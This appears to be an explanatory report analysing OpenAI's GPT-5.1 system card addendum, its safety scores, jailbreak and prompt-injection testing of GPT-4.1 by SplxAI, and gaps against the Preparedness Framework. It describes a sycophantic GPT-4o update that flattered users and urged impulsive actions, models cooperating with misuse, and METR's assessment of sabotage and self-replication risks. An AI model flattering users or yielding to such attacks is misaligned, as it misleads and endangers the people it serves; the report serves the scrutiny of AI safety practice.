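# OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card addendum and safety documentation for incremental model updates

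## What the GPT-5.1 addendum is and what came before it

GPT-5.1 is an update to GPT-5, the family of language models that OpenAI began using in its chatbot ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI released it on 12 November 2025 in two versions. GPT-5.1 Instant, the conversational model, can reason before it answers when a question calls for it. GPT-5.1 Thinking always reasons first and varies how long it spends. On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a four-page document on the safety of the two models. The addendum is short because it refers readers to an earlier, much longer document for most of what a safety report normally contains.

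### Basic terms

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, known risks and safeguards. OpenAI described its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, as an account of how it built and trained the model, evaluated its capabilities and strengthened its safety. An addendum is a shorter document that reports what is new about an updated model and refers to an earlier system card for the rest.

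Addenda exist because models change more often than developers write full cards. A point release is an incremental update of a model family, usually marked by a decimal (GPT-5 to GPT-5.1) or only by a date. Point releases come quickly, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 2026 already describe changes to GPT-5.2 Instant. A snapshot is one dated version of a model. GPT-5 Instant, for example, had snapshots dated 15 August 2025 (gpt-5-instant-aug15) and 3 October (gpt-5-instant-oct3), though most people using ChatGPT would have seen the same product name throughout. A safety score therefore applies to a particular snapshot. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for live models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

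OpenAI's safety tests fall into two groups. Baseline safety evaluations are its standard pre-release tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and image inputs. They measure how the finished model responds to requests that OpenAI's policies forbid. Preparedness evaluations measure what the model can do. They are named after the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing and safeguarding models against severe harm, and cover three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, the framework sets a High threshold, the capability level at which it requires safeguards before release. For some of these tests, OpenAI trains a "helpful-only" variant of the model so that refusals don't hide its capabilities.

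The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 card that SecureBio, an outside testing group, gave the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, a set of biological tasks to carry out as an agent. With its safety training in place, the model refused every prompt. The helpful-only variant attempted the tasks and, on the whole, substantially outperformed experienced human testers, which refusal scores alone would not have shown.

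### GPT-4.1, the model without a card

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, without a system card. It said it did not plan to publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. A week later, *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), by SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI applications, described that position and disputed it. OpenAI did publish a card for o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models it also released that April, even though, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, neither model reached the High threshold in any Tracked Category of severe risk.

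Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to the rules more than to this one model. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, and Fortune (2025) reported his criticism that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models that a developer has trained further). Adler granted that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed, and he thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he asked OpenAI "to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment".

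Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI who co-wrote its test, told CyberScoop that OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, and that he expected many businesses to upgrade whether or not OpenAI called the new model a frontier model. OpenAI's announcement supports his account of the marketing. In it, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had also accused AI companies of cutting corners on safety that month, but she was responding to reports of shorter testing times, not to the missing card.

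In OpenAI's first response, a spokesperson directed CyberScoop to passages of the new Preparedness Framework, which focuses on severe harms, and to a 2023 post in which the company said it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The 2023 post predates the decision, but the framework is an awkward defence because OpenAI published it the day after releasing GPT-4.1.

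A fuller answer came on 14 May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued on X that the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. He concluded, in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?*, that "the safety considerations here, while substantial, are different from frontier models". This is a reasonable argument about Preparedness evaluations, because if o3 fell short of the High threshold, a less capable model probably would too. It applies much less to everyday behaviour, where a weaker model can easily do worse than a stronger one.

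Everyday behaviour was what SplxAI tested. Its researchers built a financial-advice chatbot and planted invented secrets, among them an administrator login, in the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model. They then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in 11 categories, from data theft to off-topic requests. They used three versions of the prompt:

- With a prompt designed for GPT-4o and left unchanged, GPT-4.1 failed more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI puts the ratio at more than two in its summary and at three in the body of the same post.
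- With the prompt lightly edited to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, the newer model failed three times as often.
- With a prompt written from scratch for GPT-4.1, the model rejected most of the attacks. Jurinčić told CyberScoop that this prompt took his team four to five hours.

The widest gap was in requests outside the chatbot's job. GPT-4o carried out about 9% of these and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%.

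There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. SplxAI sells the tool it used, keeps the full list of scenarios private, and tested only one chatbot. It did not try the third prompt on GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether the gap closed. Several of its example failures, such as answering a trivia question or converting units, would be unwelcome to a bank but endanger no one. The test does support the narrower claim that a business may get different safety behaviour if it replaces one model with the next and changes nothing else. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that a later test by the AI company Anthropic found both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o willing to cooperate with misuse, so that test does not confirm that the newer model was worse.

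### From the GPT-5 card to the GPT-5.1 addendum

OpenAI documented GPT-5 far more fully. The system card of 7 August 2025 covers the fast model, called gpt-5-main in the card, and gpt-5-thinking, with some results for smaller versions in an appendix. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency and other forms of distress among users, and expected to share more soon. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tested gpt-5-thinking before release, had also found room for improvement in how the model responded to some people who appeared to be in mental or emotional distress.

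The model in ChatGPT then changed twice in two months. The 15 August snapshot of GPT-5 Instant came eight days after the card. On 3 October OpenAI replaced it with a new default model, revised with the help of more than 170 mental health experts to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI published the safety documentation for this change, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on 27 October, when people had already been using the new model for 24 days. The addendum compares the August and October snapshots on baseline safety evaluations. OpenAI said the update reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%.

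OpenAI published the GPT-5.1 addendum without that delay, on release day, 12 November. The addendum gives scores for both earlier snapshots of GPT-5 Instant beside those of the new model. It has no column for gpt-5-main, so readers cannot follow the fast model's scores directly from the August card to the addendum.

### What the addendum contains

The introduction describes the two models and says that their safety mitigations are "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI does not list any differences. The introduction also explains that OpenAI's baseline safety evaluations now cover mental health (signs of delusions, psychosis or mania) and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT), both added with the October addendum.

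The section on disallowed content takes up most of the document. Its main table gives results in 13 categories, including harassment, extremism and self-harm, on the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's internal set of deliberately hard conversations modelled on real use. The measure is not_unsafe, the share of responses that an automated grader finds free of disallowed content. After the table, OpenAI describes where the new models did worse than their predecessors and reports early observations from live users on mental health, emotional reliance, and self-harm and suicide. It gives only directions and degrees of confidence for the live observations, not figures.

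The rest of the baseline results cover jailbreaks and image inputs. For jailbreaks, OpenAI adapted an academic test called StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into a request for disallowed content. OpenAI grades the responses the same way as before and reports one overall score per model. For image inputs, a table shows how the models handle disallowed combinations of text and images in six categories.

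The addendum covers the Preparedness Framework in one paragraph. OpenAI says it continues to treat GPT-5.1 as High in the biological and chemical domain and to apply the corresponding safeguards. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it says that evaluations of near-final versions indicate no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. The paragraph doesn't name these evaluations or give their scores, and it mentions no new biology tests.

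The only new measurements the addendum publishes are therefore of baseline behaviour. For the safety mitigations, the biological and chemical designation and the safeguards that go with it, the addendum relies on earlier documents, some of which rely on older ones. The GPT-5 card refers readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, for its model of how attackers might cause biological harm. OpenAI also states in the GPT-5 card that it did no additional testing of the automated monitors that block dangerous biological content, because it had used the same ones for ChatGPT agent. The card reprints the scores from the ChatGPT agent tests, and anyone applying them to GPT-5.1 has to assume that the monitors have not changed since.

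It is also somewhat unclear which models the safeguards cover. In August, OpenAI applied the High designation to gpt-5-thinking and described monitors running on all traffic to that model and its mini version, but it did not describe the same coverage for the fast model. The addendum refers only to "GPT-5.1", which could mean Thinking alone or both versions.

### What the GPT-5 card has and the addendum lacks

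The table below sets the contents of the two documents side by side, as they stood on publication.

| Subject | GPT-5 system card, 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1 addendum, 12 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Older standard set and Production Benchmarks | Production Benchmarks, with mental health and emotional reliance added |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject, four groups of prompts | StrongReject, one overall score |
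| Image inputs | Scores by category | Scores in six categories |
| Sycophancy | Offline scores and live measurements | None |
| Instruction hierarchy and prompt injection | Tests of both | None |
| Hallucination | Tests on ChatGPT conversations and public benchmarks | None |
| Deception | Four tests, plus monitoring of the model's reasoning | None |
| Health, languages, social bias | Tests of each | None |
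| Outside red-teaming | Over 400 testers, more than 5,000 hours | None |
| Biological and chemical capability | Five in-house tests and SecureBio's evaluations | Designation carried over |
| Cybersecurity | Two in-house test sets and an outside evaluation | A conclusion without scores |
| AI self-improvement | Six in-house tests and an outside evaluation | A conclusion without scores |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. A point release is unlikely to need a fresh test of performance in 13 languages, but the lack of a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, is harder to excuse. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 because it was sycophantic, and devoted a section of the GPT-5 card to showing that the new models did better. The main change OpenAI advertises in GPT-5.1 Instant is a more conversational manner, which might bring the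 problem back. The emotional reliance test covers a related problem, but a model can flatter users without making them dependent on it.

The instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put system and developer instructions above a user's, is a similar case. Of OpenAI's tests, those for this rule come closest to what SplxAI had examined in GPT-4.1. In August OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had got worse at following the rule and promised a fix. The addendum has no results for the instruction hierarchy, so it does not show whether the fix worked in gpt-5-main's successor.

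The GPT-5 card justifies the addendum's brevity on severe risks better than the addendum itself does. In August, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It adopted the High designation mainly to prepare for future updates that might be more capable. If the safeguards for that designation are already in force when an update arrives, no new finding is needed to trigger them. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risk, judged that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or replicate itself beyond human control, and that this would probably stay true after some further incremental development.

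METR limited that last judgement, though, giving the example of an improvement no greater than the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. GPT-5.1 may well fall within that limit, and its version number suggests that OpenAI considered it a small step. But the addendum contains no capability score that would let a reader check whether it does.

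## How to read the addendum's safety results

The addendum's main table gives GPT-5.1 Thinking a score of 0.747 for harassment, which means the model failed on about a quarter of the test conversations. OpenAI built that test set around cases its earlier models handled badly, so the score does not mean that a quarter of all the model's conversations contain abuse.

### What the Production Benchmarks test

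OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its recent models had scored almost perfectly on an older standard set, which could no longer detect small changes. The GPT-5 card says that both sets cover several languages, but only the newer one consists of conversations with many turns. The addendum warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent average traffic.

The automated grader is a language model that checks each response against the relevant OpenAI policy. A model that refused every request would get a perfect not_unsafe score of 1.000, and the addendum includes no matching test for needless refusals.

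Figures OpenAI published in 2026 show how much the Production Benchmarks differ from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues graded about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations from the four weeks after GPT-5.1's release, excluding business accounts, developers' traffic and users who had not agreed to share their data. GPT-5.1 Thinking produced harassing content in about 0.07% of replies. Its failure rate for harassment on the benchmarks was about 360 times higher.

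Choosing conversations this way also biases comparisons between models. If a test consists of cases where older models failed, those models will almost inevitably score badly on it. A new model can then look better partly because nobody picked the conversations for its weaknesses. OpenAI does not say which models' failures it used, so readers can't correct for this.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the two tests the company added in October, one for mental health and one for emotional reliance. Each used more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were highly likely to draw out bad responses. The emotional reliance test is meant to separate healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The mental health test does not cover depression, because OpenAI believed its work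 on suicide and self-harm already addressed depression's most acute form.

Clinicians do not always agree on what counts as a failure in these conversations. OpenAI found that when they rated responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI does not report how often the automated grader agreed with the clinicians.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, complained that the addendum gives "vanishingly little detail" about the Production Benchmarks beyond the names of the categories. He then quoted the one-sentence definitions of the two new tests from the October addendum, which he had missed when it came out. That addendum and OpenAI's post from the same day give some of the detail he wanted for those two categories, including two examples of good responses in the post.

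His complaint still applies to the other 11 categories. Neither addendum includes sample conversations for them or the instructions OpenAI gives the grader. The categories also changed. OpenAI listed "non-violent hate" and "hate/threatening" separately in October, but the November table has a single row for hate and a new one for violence.

### Turning scores into failure rates

Subtracting a score from 1 gives the failure rate, which is easier to compare when scores are close to perfect. The table below lists the failure rate, as a percentage, for every Production Benchmarks score in the addendum. Lower is better.

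| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 13.5 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 14.7 |
| Illicit, violent | 4.6 | 6.6 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| Personal data | 3.4 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harassment | 18.5 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Hate | 11.7 | 16.1 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
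| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Violence | 5.4 | 7.0 | 17.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Sexual | 9.4 | 10.5 | 21.8 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Sexual/minors | 4.7 | 9.9 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Self-harm, intent | 4.1 | 4.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 2.1 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Mental health | 53.4 | 31.6 | 74.9 | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 18.8 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 |

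For emotional reliance, the October snapshot of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.986 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, which means the failure rate rose almost fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.5%. For mental health, the score fell from 0.944 to 0.883, and the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. OpenAI calls both changes slight regressions. "Slight" is defensible for a drop of four to six percentage points on a deliberately hard test, but readers can't tell from it how large the relative increase in failures was.

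GPT-5.1 Thinking's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 9.9% on sexual content involving minors and from 2.1% to 5.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. Its failure rate on mental health fell from 53.4% to 31.6%, but was still nearly three times that of GPT-5.1 Instant.

Ratios can mislead too. GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate on extremism was half its predecessor's, but the drop was only from 2.2% to 1.1%. Ratios are best read alongside the difference in percentage points.

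### How the baseline changes the verdict

GPT-5.1 Instant does better than the August snapshot of GPT-5 Instant in all 13 categories. Against the October snapshot, it does better in seven, ties in one and does worse in five. OpenAI reports both comparisons. The August comparison measures progress since shortly after GPT-5's launch, but the October snapshot was the default model in ChatGPT when GPT-5.1 arrived, so it is the better baseline for judging how the update affected users.

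The August comparison also makes GPT-5.1 look better because it includes the gains from the October update. The LessWrong post *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* points out that the change from August to October was much bigger than the move to GPT-5.1. On mental health, the October update cut failures by 69 percentage points, and failures then rose by six points with GPT-5.1 Instant. Measured from August, this still looks like a large improvement.

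The addendum compares GPT-5.1 Thinking only with GPT-5 Thinking. The newer model scores lower in ten of the 13 categories, the same in one and higher in two. Some of the declines are tiny, such as a tenth of a percentage point for self-harm intent, so the count makes the model look worse than it is. Even so, a reader of OpenAI's overall summary, which says both models perform comparably to their predecessors, would not expect most of the Thinking model's scores to have fallen.

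### What the prose names and what it leaves out

For GPT-5.1 Instant, the addendum's text names four of the five categories that declined from October: sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. It omits the fifth, sexual content involving minors, where failures rose from 3.9% to 4.3%, but the omission matters little.

The text on GPT-5.1 Thinking is less complete. OpenAI reports "light regressions" for harassment, hateful language and "disallowed sexual content", and later mentions emotional reliance. It omits the lower scores for violence, the two illicit categories and the two self-harm categories. Most of these declines are small, but failures on self-harm instructions more than doubled. The addendum's paragraph on self-harm and suicide covers only the measurements on live users, which looked better, while the paragraphs on mental health and emotional reliance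 cover both kinds of result.

The phrase "disallowed sexual content" is ambiguous because the table has one row for sexual content and another for sexual content involving minors. If the phrase refers only to the first row, OpenAI didn't mention that failures doubled in the second, which is one of the most serious categories. If it covers both rows, OpenAI described that doubling as light.

Press coverage did not fill these gaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* added violence to the list of categories where the Thinking model declined, but did not mention self-harm instructions or minors. It also attributed to OpenAI's evaluation the idea that more empathetic replies might make the model less strict, but the addendum does not explain any of the declines.

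Data from live traffic later showed which omissions mattered. Williams and colleagues found that sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 Thinking to 9.4 with GPT-5.1 Thinking, while other sexual content became less common. The rate for self-harm content barely changed, from 5.6 to 5.5, so the decline in performance on self-harm instructions was not accompanied by a rise in such content in ordinary use.

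### Jailbreaks and images

On StrongReject, the jailbreak test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976, up from 0.850 for the October snapshot. This cut the failure rate from 15.0% to 2.4%, the clearest safety gain in the addendum. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.967, which OpenAI reasonably describes as on par.

OpenAI's October addendum gave the October snapshot scores between 0.957 and 0.981 on four groups of StrongReject prompts, far above the 0.850 OpenAI reported for the same snapshot in November. The November test probably used a filtered set of prompts, although the November addendum does not mention a filter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, came out a month later and reprints the November scores of 0.850 and 0.976 under the label "StrongReject filtered". It explains that OpenAI had removed the prompts on which all its models were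 consistently safe. On the full set, the improvement would be smaller.

StrongReject also relies on known jailbreaks, so a high score is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaced it with a harder test in which attackers adapt over several turns. GPT-5.1 Thinking did substantially worse on that test than the two later models OpenAI compared it with.

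OpenAI acknowledges one decline in the image tests. For prompts about self-harm, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936 against its predecessor's 0.976, so failures rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. GPT-5.1 Instant's score also fell in this category, from 0.975 to 0.960, but the addendum's text doesn't mention it. In the other five categories, every model scored 0.980 or higher.

Some or all of the image decline may not have been real. OpenAI reported in December that its staff had checked GPT-5.2's failures on this test by hand and found that the grader had marked some acceptable responses as unsafe. The GPT-5.4 card gives GPT-5.1 Thinking a new score of 0.987, a failure rate of 1.3%, but no new score for GPT-5 Thinking, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any decline remains.

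### Why live measurements can disagree with the tests

Before releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI also tried the new models on a small share of live users and compared them with the models already in service (A/B testing). It then estimated how often each model responded badly in three sensitive areas. The table shows the direction of these online measurements next to the offline results. The baseline is the October snapshot for Instant and GPT-5 Thinking for Thinking.

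| Area | Model | Offline result | Online result | Stated confidence in online result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Instant | Worse | Slightly better | Low |
| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Instant | Worse | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Worse | Better | High |
| Self-harm and suicide | GPT-5.1 Instant | Better | No change | Low |
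| Self-harm and suicide | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Worse | Better | Low |

In three of the six rows, the two methods show changes in opposite directions. One of these is GPT-5.1 Thinking's improvement on emotional reliance, the only online result in which OpenAI expresses high confidence.

Chance may account for some of the disagreement, because bad responses in these areas are so rare that a small trial includes few of them. In October OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of a million messages would include around 100 of these, and the model would handle only some of them badly, so a few cases either way could reverse the result.

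The two methods also cover different conversations. The offline tests are close to a worst case. OpenAI describes them as typically very long conversations in which past models have already behaved badly, so the new model has to recover from a situation it did not create. In live use, the model writes all of its own replies, so one that rarely encourages dependence may seldom reach the point where the offline test begins. A new model could therefore improve in live use and still get worse at recovering from earlier bad replies.

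OpenAI later built tests closer to live use, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.753 on mental health and 0.857 on emotional reliance in these tests, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card. The card has no matching scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so we can't tell from these scores which method gave the right result for the update.

More direct evidence suggests that the Production Benchmarks predict live behaviour poorly. Williams and colleagues compared benchmark scores, recalculated after changes to the grader, with real rates in nine categories. For the move from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, the benchmark predicted the direction of change correctly in four of the nine. Over three successive releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the benchmark predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, about as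 many as expected by chance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls hard tests crucial for situations that almost never arise in ordinary traffic. The paper's alternative, replaying past conversations with a new model, cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The declines in the addendum are therefore better evidence about how the models behave in extreme conversations than about what most people will see.

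### What the missing sample sizes leave open

The addendum does not give the number of conversations in any category or a margin of error for any score. The GPT-5 card, published in August, was somewhat better because it identified which of the fast model's declines on the Production Benchmarks were statistically significant and which OpenAI attributed to noise.

Whether a difference between two models could be chance depends heavily on the size of the test. If a model fails at rate p on n conversations, the standard error of that rate (its typical chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and the 95% margin is about twice that. GPT-5.1 Thinking's failure rate on sexual content involving minors rose by 5.2 percentage points. With 100 conversations, the margin would be about 7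 points, and the rise could easily be chance. With 1,000, it would be about 2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

In October OpenAI said its tests of mental health, emotional reliance, and self-harm and suicide each had more than 1,000 conversations. If the mental health and emotional reliance tests still had 1,000 conversations each in November, the margins of error for GPT-5.1 Instant would be about 2.5 points on mental health and 1.6 on emotional reliance. Its scores fell by 6.1 and 4.1 points, so both declines were probably real changes in performance on the tests.

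Other categories may contain far fewer conversations. In the November addendum and the December card, every personal data score is 1.000, 0.966 or 0.931. These scores match zero, one and two failures out of 29 conversations, although a larger set could produce the same figures. If the set is that small, GPT-5.1 Thinking's improvement over GPT-5 Thinking in November is a difference of one conversation. In December, OpenAI scored the same model at 0.931, below GPT-5 Thinking's 0.966.

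Scores for the same snapshot also changed between the October and November addenda. The August version of GPT-5 Instant rose from 0.507 to 0.688 on emotional reliance, too large a rise to be chance if the test had 1,000 conversations. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, so it may have changed the conversations or the grader. On self-harm intent, the October addendum reported 0.874 for the August snapshot and 0.933 for the October one, but the November addendum gave both 0.893. Readers can therefore compare models within one table, but not across documents.

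The not_unsafe measure counts a mildly inappropriate reply and a dangerous one as the same failure, so larger samples would not reveal how serious the failures were. In August, OpenAI researchers read the fast model's failures on sexual content and judged them to be of low severity. The addendum reports no such review, even for the category involving minors.

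## Checking the addendum against OpenAI's promises

By November 2025, OpenAI had made several public promises about how it would test updated models and what it would publish about them. The most detailed are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took its current form that April. OpenAI made more in May 2025, after it withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update and when it launched a web page for safety scores. It had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By OpenAI's description, companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework and share information about how they reduce risk. Those commitments are too general to determine what a company should publish with a single update.

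### Does the Preparedness Framework cover GPT-5.1?

Section 3.2 limits the framework to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is the internal report in which OpenAI describes its protections against a severe risk and how well they work. An update that could reach a threshold can therefore still fall outside the framework if OpenAI already has the necessary protections in place.

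OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff use it
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
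- incremental updates or distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A footnote adds that when OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that did not cross a High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

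When the framework does cover a model, OpenAI must run automated capability tests before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming.

The rule for incremental updates is somewhat circular, since in practice OpenAI has to test for unexpected gains to find out whether the framework requires testing. It ran such tests on GPT-5.1 in at least two of the three Tracked Categories.

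OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High in the biological and chemical category and kept the same safeguards for GPT-5.1. The framework allows this, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. The addendum does not mention the next threshold, Critical, which the safeguards for High do not cover. A model at that threshold could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. The omission is small, because in August OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking had reached even High.

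It is harder to tell whether the addendum's biological designation of "GPT-5.1" covered Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* describes that model as the first Instant model the company treats as High in its cybersecurity and biological and chemical categories. This could mean that no earlier Instant model was High in biology, in which case the designation covered only Thinking and OpenAI published no biological finding for GPT-5.1 Instant. It could also mean that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first to be High in both categories at once.

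The difference matters because GPT-5.1 Instant can now reason before answering. OpenAI says in the framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Instant is probably weaker at biology than Thinking, but that does not mean it falls below the High threshold.

**Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.** In these two categories, OpenAI uses the framework's own test and concludes that the GPT-5.1 models have no "plausible chance" of reaching High. If that is right, the framework does not cover them in either category. The footnote on derived models supports the same conclusion if OpenAI made GPT-5.1 by further training GPT-5. The addendum calls the models "the next iteration" of GPT-5 but does not say whether they were made that way.

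The conclusion is based on tests of near-final versions of the models, a practice OpenAI had been criticized for with o1. NBC Miami's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reports that Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the practice in an interview. He argued that the minor changes made after the tests could not have significantly improved o1's intelligence or reasoning, but conceded that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI disclosed that it had tested near-final versions, but not what changed afterwards.

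### Who decides what counts as a frontier model?

The framework could still cover GPT-5.1 because of the words "every frontier model". OpenAI does not define "frontier model" there. It had excluded GPT-4.1 partly because o3 was more intelligent, but it could hardly give that reason for excluding GPT-5.1 Thinking, the direct successor to the reasoning model it launched in August.

On a strict reading, then, the framework covers GPT-5.1 regardless of its chance of reaching a new threshold. The four entries could also be read as illustrations of the general test, in which case an update with no plausible chance of reaching a threshold isn't covered, however advanced it is. The second reading seems more natural because OpenAI introduces the entries as examples, and a separate entry for incremental updates would add little if every update to a frontier model already counted.

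The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning and to let employees request a summary, but it does not promise to publish them. The addendum doesn't mention the group, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group ruled on GPT-5.1 or which reading it prefers.

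The same problem came up with a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* criticizes OpenAI for releasing it in March 2026 with no system card of its own and, as far as the writers knew, no safety evaluations. Anyone can confirm that a card is missing, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether OpenAI ran the tests, because Capabilities Reports stay internal under the framework.

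### What OpenAI promised to publish

In Section 5.2 of the framework, on public disclosure, OpenAI promises to release information about its Preparedness results for "major deployments" and lists what this will include. The table compares that list with the addendum.

| Promised for major deployments | What the GPT-5.1 addendum gives |
|---|---|
| Scope of the testing | Unnamed evaluations of near-final versions, for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
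| Capability evaluations for each Tracked Category | A conclusion for two categories and a carried-over designation for the third, with no scores |
| Reasoning for the decision to deploy | No explicit account |
| Other context that was decisive | A short description of the models, with nothing identified as decisive |
| Safeguards, if the model is beyond High | A reference to the safeguards used for GPT-5 |

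If GPT-5.1 was a major deployment, the addendum falls short of OpenAI's promises, most clearly on capability evaluations. OpenAI allows itself to summarise or redact results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". But it had published GPT-5's scores in all three categories three months earlier, so neither reason seems to rule out publishing the equivalent scores for GPT-5.1.

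One could more generously treat the addendum and the GPT-5 system card as a single disclosure. This works reasonably well for the safeguards, which OpenAI says it carried over, but not for capability evaluations, because the scores in the GPT-5 card are for different models.

If GPT-5.1 was not a major deployment, section 5.2 required nothing and the addendum was voluntary. OpenAI doesn't define "major" in the framework and uses the word loosely elsewhere. Its May 2025 post about GPT-4o says OpenAI publishes system cards for "big new launches", but also calls five changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness "major updates". Most people would consider the launch of two new models major when they have their own version number and are presented as the successors to GPT-5. OpenAI can still defend a narrower meaning, since the framework doesn't rule it out.

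### The GPT-4o episode and the promise that followed

OpenAI made its promises about incremental updates in response to a faulty update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

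The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

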